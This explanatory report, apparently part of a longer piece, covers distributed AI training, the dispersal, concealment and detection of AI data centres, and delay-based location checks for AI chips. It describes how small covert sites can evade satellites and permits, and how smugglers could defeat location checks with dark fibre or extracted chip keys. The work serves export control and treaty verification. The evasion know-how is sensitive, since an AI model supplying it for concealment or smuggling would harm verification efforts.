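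Frontier AI companies have little reason to train models over the internet, since they can afford better sites and faster links. This kind of training matters more to governments, because rules that apply only to large data centres would not cover it.

### What companies do now

Developers already train single models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. According to Epoch AI, Google also divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings, which Epoch suspects were close together. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

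The largest announced link is Microsoft's. The Russian trade publication ServerNews, in *Глава Microsoft пообещал досрочно ввести в эксплуатацию самый мощный в мире*, reports that the company will connect its Fairwater campus in Atlanta directly to the one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 km away. The campuses would be far enough apart that a local disaster would not hit both. But they would also be two of the largest targets in the country, and Microsoft could lose a large part of the joint training run if it lost either one.

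Equipment makers have begun to sell networks for this purpose under the name "scale-across". Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* mentions products from Cisco and Marvell, as well as Google's Virgo network, which treats a whole campus as one system. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) claims that the storage company and its partners joined two data centres over 83 km of fibre at 136 Tb/s. At that speed, the trillion-parameter exchange would take about an eighth of a second. This is a sales claim, but the stated round trip of 0.9 milliseconds is about how long light would take to travel that distance and back through glass.

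Most frontier training still appears to be synchronous, meaning that all the chips must wait for the slowest messages before continuing. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes the network of OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, which trained their latest frontier models. The network is designed for synchronous training and routes data around broken links so that a job can survive many network failures, but it can't make up for the loss of a building full of chips.

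Companies usually link sites because one place lacks enough power, cooling or space. They may then choose neighbouring sites on the same grid and within range of the same attack, as Amazon did in the Gulf. An operator that wants protection also needs distance between the sites and separate power supplies.

### How much protection the operator gains

If an attack destroys k of n equal sites and the rest can continue, the operator loses k/n of its compute. The table shows the effect on a 90-day run that loses one site halfway through and gets no replacement. The last column gives the chance that at least one site is hit during the run, assuming each site independently has a 2% chance of being hit.

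| Number of sites | Compute lost with one site | Delay to the run | Chance that at least one site is hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Until replaced | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 45 days | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | 11 days | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 5 days | 18% |
| 20 | 5% | 2 days | 33% |

The average loss is the same in every row. With 20 sites, the operator expects to lose 20 × 2% = 0.4 sites, which is 2% of its compute, just as with one site. Dispersal makes small losses more likely and large ones less likely. An operator with one site has a 2% chance of losing all its compute, while an operator with 20 has about a one in 1,700 chance of losing a fifth or more.

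Dispersal lowers the average loss only if the attacker can't attack more sites in response. If compute is divided equally among sites, a saboteur or a state with three weapons that can reach their targets could destroy all of it when there are three sites, but only 15% when there are 20. A great power with hundreds of missiles could hit all 20, though it would have to plan a much larger attack and could hardly present it as a limited one. Small sites are also less attractive targets. If an attacker must destroy at least a third of the compute to gain anything, it gains nothing by hitting one site out of 20.

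All this assumes that the surviving sites can continue the run. If the run needs every site, it stops whenever any one of them does, and the last column becomes the chance of at least one interruption, which is 33% with 20 sites and 2% with one. If each interruption lasts ten days and rarely overlaps with another, the operator expects to lose four days per run with 20 sites and a fifth of a day with one. A single site would then be safer, unless the operator feared a complete loss much more than a delay.

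The effect of losing a site depends on the training method. Training with Decoupled DiLoCo continues without the missing site. Data-parallel training stops, but good software can restart it on the remaining sites. Some developers also split a model by layers, so that data passes from one group of chips to the next. If those groups are at different sites, no site has a complete model, and the run needs all of them. A buyer of dispersed capacity should therefore ask the operator to disconnect a whole site during a test training run, and should measure how long the other sites are idle.

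### What the sites still share

Twenty sites that use the same training software can all fail from the same fault. If there is a 1% chance that a bug or cyberattack stops every site, adding more sites won't reduce that chance. Distributed training can even spread a fault, because the sites combine their results. A site that sends corrupted parameters damages the shared model unless the operator checks each contribution before averaging it.

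The sites also depend on the fibre between them. Cables often follow the same highways, and two routes listed as separate in a contract may share a trench for part of the way. If the sites form a ring, data can still reach every site after one break, though more slowly, but two breaks would cut some sites off from the rest. DiLoCo tolerates short outages better, since each site can keep training alone. In the small models that Douillard and colleagues tested, quality hardly suffered with up to 1,000 steps between exchanges. At 5 seconds a step, that would allow an outage of over an hour.

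An operator depends on the same few factories for replacement chips however many sites it has. The sites also share some staff, such as the engineers who run the training job, and a malicious engineer could stop the whole run from a desk.

Spreading training over several sites increases the risk of theft. In both DiLoCo and data parallelism, every site holds the full set of parameters, so with 20 sites a thief can choose the least protected one. The draft SL5 standard limits moving parameters out of a facility, which conflicts with training that sends them between cities at every step, even if the operator encrypts the links.

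### Guarding many perimeters

Splitting a square campus into n smaller squares with the same total area multiplies the total length of fence by the square root of n, or about 4.5 for 20 sites. If each of the 20 sites needs 100 guards, each costing $100,000 a year, the guards cost $200 million a year in total. A single campus with the same number of guards per kilometre of fence would spend about $45 million. The difference of about $155 million a year is negligible for a 10 GW project costing $240 billion.

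Using several sites makes it harder to find enough qualified people. The SL5 draft requires two highly cleared posts in each Red Zone. Filling them takes about ten employees, so 20 sites with one Red Zone each would need about 200. Every site also needs its own technicians. More sites therefore mean more people with access, any of whom could be an insider threat.

Air defence is the largest cost of dispersal. A Patriot battery costs more than $1 billion, so protecting 20 scattered sites with one each would cost over $20 billion, and no army would spare that many batteries for one company. An operator therefore has to choose between spreading its sites out and placing them where a few batteries can cover them all. This is a weak argument for concentration for a private American operator, which can't buy missile defences anyway. A government that already has batteries around a base or a capital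 might reasonably choose to concentrate its sites there.

### Germany's dispersed aircraft industry

The best-documented case of an industry dispersing under attack is German aircraft production in the Second World War. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, set up in 1944, studied it using captured records and interviews with German managers. As Allied raids grew heavier in 1943 and 1944, Germany moved work from its large aircraft plants to hundreds of smaller ones, some in mines and tunnels.

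German aircraft production survived the bombing well. In the last week of February 1944 the Allies began a concentrated attack on the aircraft plants, and within weeks they had hit every one they knew of. According to the survey's summary report on the European war (1945), the German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. Dispersal was not the only reason. The industry had spare capacity before the raids, machine tools often survived when the buildings around them collapsed, and German factories were turning out more fighters, which take less work to build than bombers.

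Dispersal also interrupted production while the machines were moved, and the smaller plants needed more managers and workers for the same output. Many of them made only parts, so trains had to carry wings, engines and fuselages to assembly plants. When the Allies shifted their attacks to the railways in the autumn of 1944, the parts stopped arriving. The survey judged the attack on transport to be the decisive blow to the German economy.

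A training run spread over several sites need not have that weakness. The German plants each did part of the job, like sites that hold different layers of one model. With data parallelism or DiLoCo, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, so a site that loses its connection can keep working for a while.

The German air force also ran out of fuel, which came mainly from a few large synthetic oil plants that Germany could not easily disperse. Allied bombing cut the output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September, which left many of the new aircraft unable to fly. AI sites depend on electricity and chips in the same way. If twenty training sites share one regional grid, they can all lose power at once, and if the chip factories stop, no site can replace the chips it loses.

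## Hiding a site or making it mobile

Dispersal gives an attacker more targets, but the sites' addresses may all still be public. An operator could instead try to keep a site secret, or move it so often that records of its location go out of date. Brookings calls data centres "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable". That is true of the largest ones, but smaller sites are much harder to find.

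### What gives a site away

Large sites are easiest to spot during construction. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame and add a roof, and each stage looks different from above. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which is sharp enough to show cleared land. The Federation of American Scientists used these and sharper images to follow a 100 MW site at Ajman in the UAE. Clearings were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations.

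The May 2024 image shows a building site, but nothing in it identifies the site as a data centre. The Federation therefore considers satellite images better for tracking a known site than for finding an unknown one.

Cooling units, generators and a substation distinguish a finished site from a warehouse of the same size, which has lorries and loading bays instead. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how small a site can get before such signs stop being useful. They count about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent:

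- At 10 MW, a site needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres, about the size of a supermarket. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them stands out.
- At 1 MW, the site uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels.
- At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

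The table extends the comparison to other signs. The sizes are approximate, and those for generators and water are rough calculations.

| Sign | Who can observe it | Where it stops being distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| Earthworks and new buildings | Anyone with satellite images | About 10 MW |
| Cooling equipment | Anyone with sharp satellite images, or aircraft if the country allows them | Between 10 MW and 1 MW |
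| Backup generators | Satellites, and the office that issues air-quality permits | About 10 MW, which needs four or five large units, as a big hospital might |
| Grid connection and steady demand | The electricity company and its government | Below 10 MW |
| Water use | The water company | About 10 MW, where evaporative cooling uses as much as 300 American homes |
| Heat | Thermal satellites and drones | About 10 MW for the Landsat-8 satellite, whose thermal pixels cover five times the area of the building |
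| Chip purchases | Chip makers, sellers, customs and intelligence services | Depends on the size of the order, not of the site |
| Workers and leaks | Intelligence services, journalists and neighbours | No fixed size, but fewer people know about a small site |

Electricity records may not be enough to identify a data centre, because cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw nearly the same power day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

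Searchers can also use chip sales to trace who owns AI chips, though this doesn't reveal which building the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since many small buyers probably own most of those chips.

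Keeping an address out of the news may not be enough either, as Iran's map of Stargate UAE showed.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

The most detailed public search for AI sites began in November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of 13 sites. The database grew to 99 sites within a year. Epoch's analysts usually start with a news story, a company announcement or another database. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

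They then look for permits. An application for an air-quality permit typically gives the number and power of the backup generators. Operators often install enough to run the whole site, so their combined power suggests the site's peak demand, though some of the largest sites now have much less backup. For one patchwork site, Epoch combined land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

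The cooling equipment allows a separate estimate, because nearly all the electricity that a site uses turns into heat. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products then gives the capacity of each unit, and Epoch AI calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

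Epoch estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of server and network power. With a typical allowance of 1.74 times the chip's own power, a 100 MW site full of one-kilowatt chips would hold about 57,000 of them. If Epoch doesn't know the type of chip, it infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

In checks against other evidence, the cooling model's results fell between 77% and 118% of the reference figure, within Epoch's stated usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4. But Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so errors could be larger at an unfamiliar kind of site. At one such site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

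The method does not work for some sites. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Permits are hard to find in many countries, and obscure sites under 100 MW may never appear in the news. Epoch can still estimate a site's power without American permits. It did so for Huawei's site at Horinger, using satellite images, company statements and the chips available to Huawei, but had no confirmation of a report that the campus might grow to 50 buildings.

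Permits and images are most useful when they don't match. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

Most of Epoch's leads come from companies that announce their projects and apply for permits, so its success does not show that it could find a site that a government was determined to hide.

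### The chance of finding a covert site

An intelligence service can also use spies, intercepted messages, sharper images and informers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of the sites that searchers could find. They don't give a probability of detection, because it depends on capabilities that agencies keep secret. They expect searchers to find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is hiding its sites, they can't rule out that some with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, though they think sites near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

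*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic about detecting small sites. It says a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips each, if it can get the chips. Twenty such clusters would total 100,000 chips, and low-bandwidth training could let them work on one model.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a single image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that better methods might find smaller sites.

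Secret nuclear programmes are a rough comparison. Western agencies discovered Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow while it was still under construction. Syria had spent about six years building a reactor at al-Kibar before Israel and the United States identified it in 2007. Iraq hid its enrichment programme better, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. These cases can't reliably show how often hiding works, because nobody can count the projects that remain secret.

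A large project has to avoid every method of detection for as long as it runs. If searchers have four independent methods, each with a 30% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76% in the first year and 99% within three years. But a government that controls the press, the electricity company and the airspace can weaken several methods at once. If all four always succeeded or failed together, the chance of detection in the first year would be only 30%.

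Splitting the project among small sites makes each one harder to find but gives searchers more sites to look for. If each of 20 sites has an independent 10% chance of discovery in a year, searchers have an 88% chance of finding at least one, but on average they find two. One undeclared site is enough for an inspector to prove that a state broke an agreement, while an attacker who wants to stop the project would, on average, still have 18 sites to find.

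Searching for small sites also produces many false alarms. If a search covers a million buildings and wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts must rule out 10,000 buildings.

A hidden 10 MW site could train better models over time without growing, because algorithms and chips are becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold and new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. Together, these trends would reduce the power needed to train a given model nearly fivefold a year. The hidden site would still fall behind the largest open sites, which benefit from the same improvements and keep expanding. Hiding a site is therefore more useful to a state that wants to reach a particular capability than to one that wants to lead the field.

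### Why burial hides the building better than its heat

Moving a gigawatt site underground hides the building but leaves most of the other signs, and excavation adds a new one. If the halls, including space for power and cooling equipment, covered ten hectares and were six metres high, digging them would produce 600,000 cubic metres of solid rock, which would take up about 900,000 cubic metres once broken. At 15 cubic metres a load, removing it would take 60,000 lorry loads, or about 40 a day for four years.

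When the site is running, searchers can look for the power lines or power station, and for the air openings or water outlets that carry away its heat. The air openings also help an attacker, as they did at Fordow.

A buried 10 MW site would need about a hundredth of the electricity and cooling of a 1 GW site, so its power use and heat would be much harder to detect. But a site of that size is already near the limit of what satellites can distinguish above ground. Burial therefore works best for sites that are already hard to spot, while a giant site could still be detected by its power use and heat.

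### Known buildings with unknown uses

A developer might also hide a training run in a known data centre. Searchers could find the building without knowing what its computers were doing, because satellite images can't distinguish a training run from a service for customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate from 2024 that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centre power, though the share has probably risen since.

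Records of chip deliveries can narrow the search for a hidden site, and inspectors can check what is inside. Sharper images of the roof would not help much.

This uncertainty gives an attacker more possible targets and a greater risk of making a mistake. A strike on the wrong data centre might destroy a bank's or hospital's records while training continued elsewhere. That may discourage an attacker who cares about civilian harm or its legal consequences, but it puts the data centres' other customers at greater risk from an attacker who does not.

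### Sites under the sea

The sea can hide computers from most satellites and cool them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines existing projects. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts, and fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

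The Chinese company Highlander is the only commercial operator of underwater data centers. It has two commercial modules off Hainan and aims for 100. The second module holds about 400 servers. Highlander's newer site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026 but is not fully submerged. Two American companies, Subsea Cloud and NetworkOcean, have announced larger plans. The paper could not verify that Subsea Cloud operates any pods, and NetworkOcean had not deployed its test capsule.

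An undersea cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150–200 MW. It would take 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each to house it, and no independently verified underwater pod has reached 2 MW. A cable from shore could supply the power, but technicians could not reach the network connections, which often need attention during a large training run.

Searchers would have their best chance of finding an undersea site while it was being installed. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Searchers can track these ships by radar satellite and by the position signals that commercial vessels broadcast. They can also watch the shipyards able to build large pressure hulls.

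Once the pods were running, the sea would spread out their heat. Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km, but that plant releases it at the surface. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5–20 km away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds. The microphones would probably have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast.

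The paper concludes that an underground site or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be a more likely way to evade a treaty. A submerged site would also be hard to guard. The 2022 explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed that an attacker can destroy seabed equipment and leave investigators arguing over who did it.

### Containers, ships and satellites

The operator of a mobile site still has to provide everything that a fixed site needs.

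| | Power | Cooling | Bandwidth | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container on land | Grid connection or generators at each stop | Outdoor coolers | Fibre at each stop, otherwise radio | Easy when parked |
| Ship or barge | Shore cable or onboard generators | Plentiful seawater | Fibre in port, satellite link at sea | Possible with a crew and spare parts |
| Satellite | Solar panels | Radiators only | Laser and radio links | Practically none |

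Containerised data centres are an established product. Manufacturers sell complete units that hold roughly 100 H100-equivalents, and denser units can draw 1 MW or more. Operators mostly use them to add capacity quickly or to put computers near a mine, factory or military unit. They can move a container by lorry but normally leave it in place for months or years.

Floating data centres exist on a small scale. In 2021 the American company Nautilus opened one of about 7 MW on a barge in Stockton, California. It stays moored and takes its power from the shore. Most larger projects have only been announced. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and its partner Kinetics announced a plan to convert a ship into a data centre of up to 73 MW by 2027. NetworkOcean advertised barges of more than 200 MW before it had tested its half-megawatt capsule.

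Unlike a moored barge, a ship at sea can change location, but radar satellites can detect it even if it stops broadcasting its position. It also has to use a satellite link instead of fibre. At one gigabit per second, that link would take almost two hours to send the 810 gigabytes of parameters in the largest Llama 3 model. A ship could therefore train a model by itself and send the result home, but it could not exchange data with another site at every training step.

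The company Starcloud has trained a very small language model in orbit, on a satellite with a single H100 launched in November 2025. Google has announced plans to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US government for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centres, though the application is better evidence of the company's ambitions than of what it can build now.

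Solar power is plentiful in orbit, but heat is hard to remove because there is no air or water to carry it away. A radiator at 27°C gives off about 0.8 kilowatts per square metre of panel, counting both sides and ignoring heat from the sun and the Earth. A 1 MW satellite would need about 1,200 square metres of radiator and about 2,500 square metres of solar panels at 30% efficiency. Many laser links between satellites carry about 100 gigabits per second, compared with 800 gigabits per second for each GPU at Meta's 83,000-GPU site.

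Satellites also offer little concealment. They move constantly, but governments and amateur astronomers can track their regular orbits, so an attacker with an anti-satellite weapon can calculate a day ahead where one will be.

### Moving a gigawatt

At an assumed 1 MW each, 946 containers would match the 946 MW that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 in early November, and 1,246 would match its newer estimate. The chips would need as much electricity as they would at a fixed site. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other equipment add 20–50% to that demand, so 946 containers would need a supply of about 1.1–1.4 GW wherever they stopped. Few places have that much power to spare, and an attacker could watch them.

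Diesel generators could supply the 946 MW that the computers alone need, but they would burn about 190 tanker loads of fuel a day. With 20 metres of road for each lorry, the containers would form a convoy 19 km long.

Every move would also interrupt training. Technicians would have to disconnect the power, cooling and thousands of optical fibres, then reconnect and test them at the next stop. If that took seven days and the operator moved the cluster every 30 days, the chips would be idle 23% of the time. Mobile missile launchers avoid most of these problems because they can wait with almost everything switched off, whereas a training cluster is useful only while drawing full power.

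Mobility suits work that a few containers can do independently. An army can take a trained model into the field. A company can run one near its customers, or use containers to restore part of its service after an attack on a fixed site. The containers don't need to move often, because their main benefit is fast delivery.

Small training runs are possible too. A 1 MW container with 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take about 20 months to complete a run the size of GPT-4's. Twenty containers together would take only a month, but they would draw 20 MW, and the satellite classifier found every site in its sample above 10 MW.

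## Checking where chips are by timing their replies

A verifier can check a chip's current location, which satellite images and sales records don't show, by sending the chip a message over the internet and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server that sent the message.

Delay-based location verification is mainly meant to catch smugglers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips through shell companies in other countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that 100,000 chips reached China this way in 2024, though the true number could be from tens of thousands to a million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export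 controls, has no reliable way to follow a chip after its first sale abroad.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne (2024) proposed using the method on AI chips. They considered it easier to confirm that a chip is outside a restricted country than to work out where in the world it is without prior information, which still raises several unsolved problems. They thought manufacturers should probably add the easier check as soon as possible.

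### The check, step by step

The check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, and a chip with a secret key stored in its hardware.

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key. Only a holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
3. The chip returns the signature, and the server stops the clock.
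4. The server checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise an accomplice near the server could store a reply and resend it after the chip had left the country.

The message has to travel to the chip and back, so the formula is:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

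Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of 150 km.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Malaysia, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so even at the speed of light (300 km per ms), a reply from there takes at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 300, or about 17 ms. A reply that takes 10 ms comes from within 1,500 km, which rules out Shenzhen. The Chinese island of Hainan is closer, at about 2,000 km, and a reply from there could arrive in just over 13 ms. A 15 ms reply would therefore rule out Shenzhen but not Hainan.

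| Round-trip time | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be, from a landmark in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 15 km | Close to the landmark |
| 1 ms | 150 km | Singapore and nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | As far away as Jakarta or Bangkok, but not Hainan or mainland China |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | Shenzhen as well |
| 133 ms | 20,000 km | Anywhere on Earth |

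A chip at its declared location can't reply at the speed of light, because signals in ordinary fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed and cables rarely run straight. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so a reply through a perfectly straight fibre would take 14 ms. That is too slow to rule out Hainan, so a verifier would need a landmark nearer to Bangkok to clear chips there. With several landmarks, each reply time puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

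### Why satellite positioning is less suitable

GPS can locate a device to within a few metres, but it is poorly suited to verifying where chips are. Its signals are too weak to pass reliably through data centre walls. They are also easy to fake, and Brass and Aarne put the cost of the equipment at as little as $200. A GPS receiver works out its own position and reports it, so the verifier has to trust a device held by the suspected smuggler.

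Locating a chip from nearby phone masts or wifi routers has similar weaknesses, and the chip would typically need an antenna. Timing is much less precise than either method, but it probably needs no new hardware. The verifier also measures the reply time on its own server.

Satellites could still help near borders. Europe's Galileo system offers signals with a cryptographic mark that shows they are genuine. The chips' owner would have to install an antenna to receive them, and the verifier would have to confirm that the chips were in the same place as the antenna.

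### How precise the result can be

A later document also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* turns Brass and Aarne's idea into a practical design, drawing on interviews with seven professors. Each landmark measures the round trip about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only add delay. The design also places more landmarks near sensitive borders. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side would need a reply in under 0.9 ms to rule out the mainland.

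Adding delay can make a chip look farther away but never nearer. Someone in Shenzhen who slows the reply only widens the area where the chip could be. A very slow reply could have come from anywhere, which is a reason to investigate.

Signing also takes time. If a chip needs 1 ms to sign, the strict formula can at best show that it is within 150 km, even if the server is in the same room. The verifier can subtract the usual signing time, but then an owner who gets the chip to sign faster could make it look nearer than it is. Checking that a chip is at a particular site requires both a nearby landmark and very fast signing.

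A verifier can narrow the result by estimating distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, though this makes the check easier to fool. In the later design, landmarks time messages to each other over known distances and draw a curve that about 95% of the measurements stay within. Suppose ordinary traffic covers at most 60 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. A chip in Shenzhen with a straight private fibre to Singapore could reply in 26 ms, and the estimate would wrongly place it within 1,560 km of Singapore, outside China. The strict formula gives a limit of 3,900 km, which includes Shenzhen. Brass and Aarne warn of this use of "dark fibre", or cable reserved for private traffic. Leasing such a line would be expensive, and investigators might notice it.

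Published accuracy figures are mostly for estimates of this kind:

| Source of the figure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brass and Aarne, for delay-based methods in general | 10–1,000 km |
| Research in Europe with 80 landmarks, cited in the later design | About 100 km |
| Research in the United States with 450 landmarks, cited in the later design | About 100 km |
| Two groups campaigning for location checks | 80 km and 97 km |
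| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 32 km at best |

The campaigners' figures come from the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation. The figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European and American studies tested general methods for locating computers on the internet, so they don't show how well the check works on AI chips behind a data centre's firewall. With an error of 100 km, the check could distinguish Malaysia from China, but could not identify which of several neighbouring data centres held the chips.

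A failed check is much weaker evidence than a passed one. An internet provider may route a message through another country even when the sender and receiver are in the same country, which makes a chip that is where it should be look too far away. The later design therefore flags a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days. Investigators can then trace the messages' route and ask the provider about it.

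### Why the key has to stay inside the chip

A timely reply shows only that something holding the chip's key is near the landmark. If a smuggler copied the key out of a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Singapore could sign replies for the chip, and they would all arrive on time. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each message to Shenzhen, and the extra distance would make the reply late.

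AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, as saying that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is so small that removing it would be difficult and require highly specialised tools. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys. But a smuggler has the chips in hand and can take as long as needed, so the difficulty of extracting keys does not by itself guarantee protection against a well-funded state.

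Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* addresses this risk by identifying a chip from its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were too small to show whether the method could tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

Most AI chips also depend on an ordinary processor in the same server to handle internet messages. That processor should only pass on what the AI chip has signed. If the landmark times a reply from the ordinary processor and receives the AI chip's signature separately, the timing shows only where the ordinary processor is.

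### What developers have built since 2024

Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that a verifier could rent most of its landmarks instead of building its own network. The article gives no distances or error for the demonstration, so the demonstration is evidence that existing chips can take part in such a check, but not of how accurate the result would be.

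Google may already use something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report cited in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware). This would be easier for Google than for a government because Google owns the chips and the buildings and has no reason to deceive itself.

Nvidia announced its own software, later named Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. A program that customers install on their servers sends Nvidia data on each chip's power use, temperature, faults and workload. TechInformed reports that the software also estimates location from the time needed to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia told Wccftech that the software shows the country where a chip is operating and that customers could choose whether to install it.

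The software also checks that chips are genuine. A chip signs a record of its firmware and settings, and Nvidia compares it with the expected values, daily or on request. Nvidia supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, its two newest generations. The H100, the chip used in the demonstration, is from the generation before Blackwell, so the service does not run this check on it.

Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence doesn't explain how the software checks location or how accurate the result is. A regulator would need to know whether Nvidia times the signed reply or a separate message from the server. Nvidia also operates the landmarks, the servers that do the timing, and it profits from selling the chips, so a government that wanted an independent check would have to use its own landmarks or audit Nvidia's.

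On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. By Nvidia's count, the software then covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about one in 200 of the advanced AI chips that all manufacturers have produced, based on the total of 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not name the chip models covered. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites but has disclosed no penalties for refusing to comply.

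### The Chip Security Act

Congress has spent a year and a half deciding whether to make location checks compulsory. In early May 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to require tracking of chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May, and a bipartisan group including Foster introduced it in the House on 15 May. It included only the tracking requirement.

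The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. It did not specify a technique. It would also have required exporters to report evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Later versions gave companies more choice and more time. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable methods:

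- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular certificates from an American-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Department approves

An amendment dated 29 August 2025, also from the House Rules Committee, extended the deadline from 180 days to a year.

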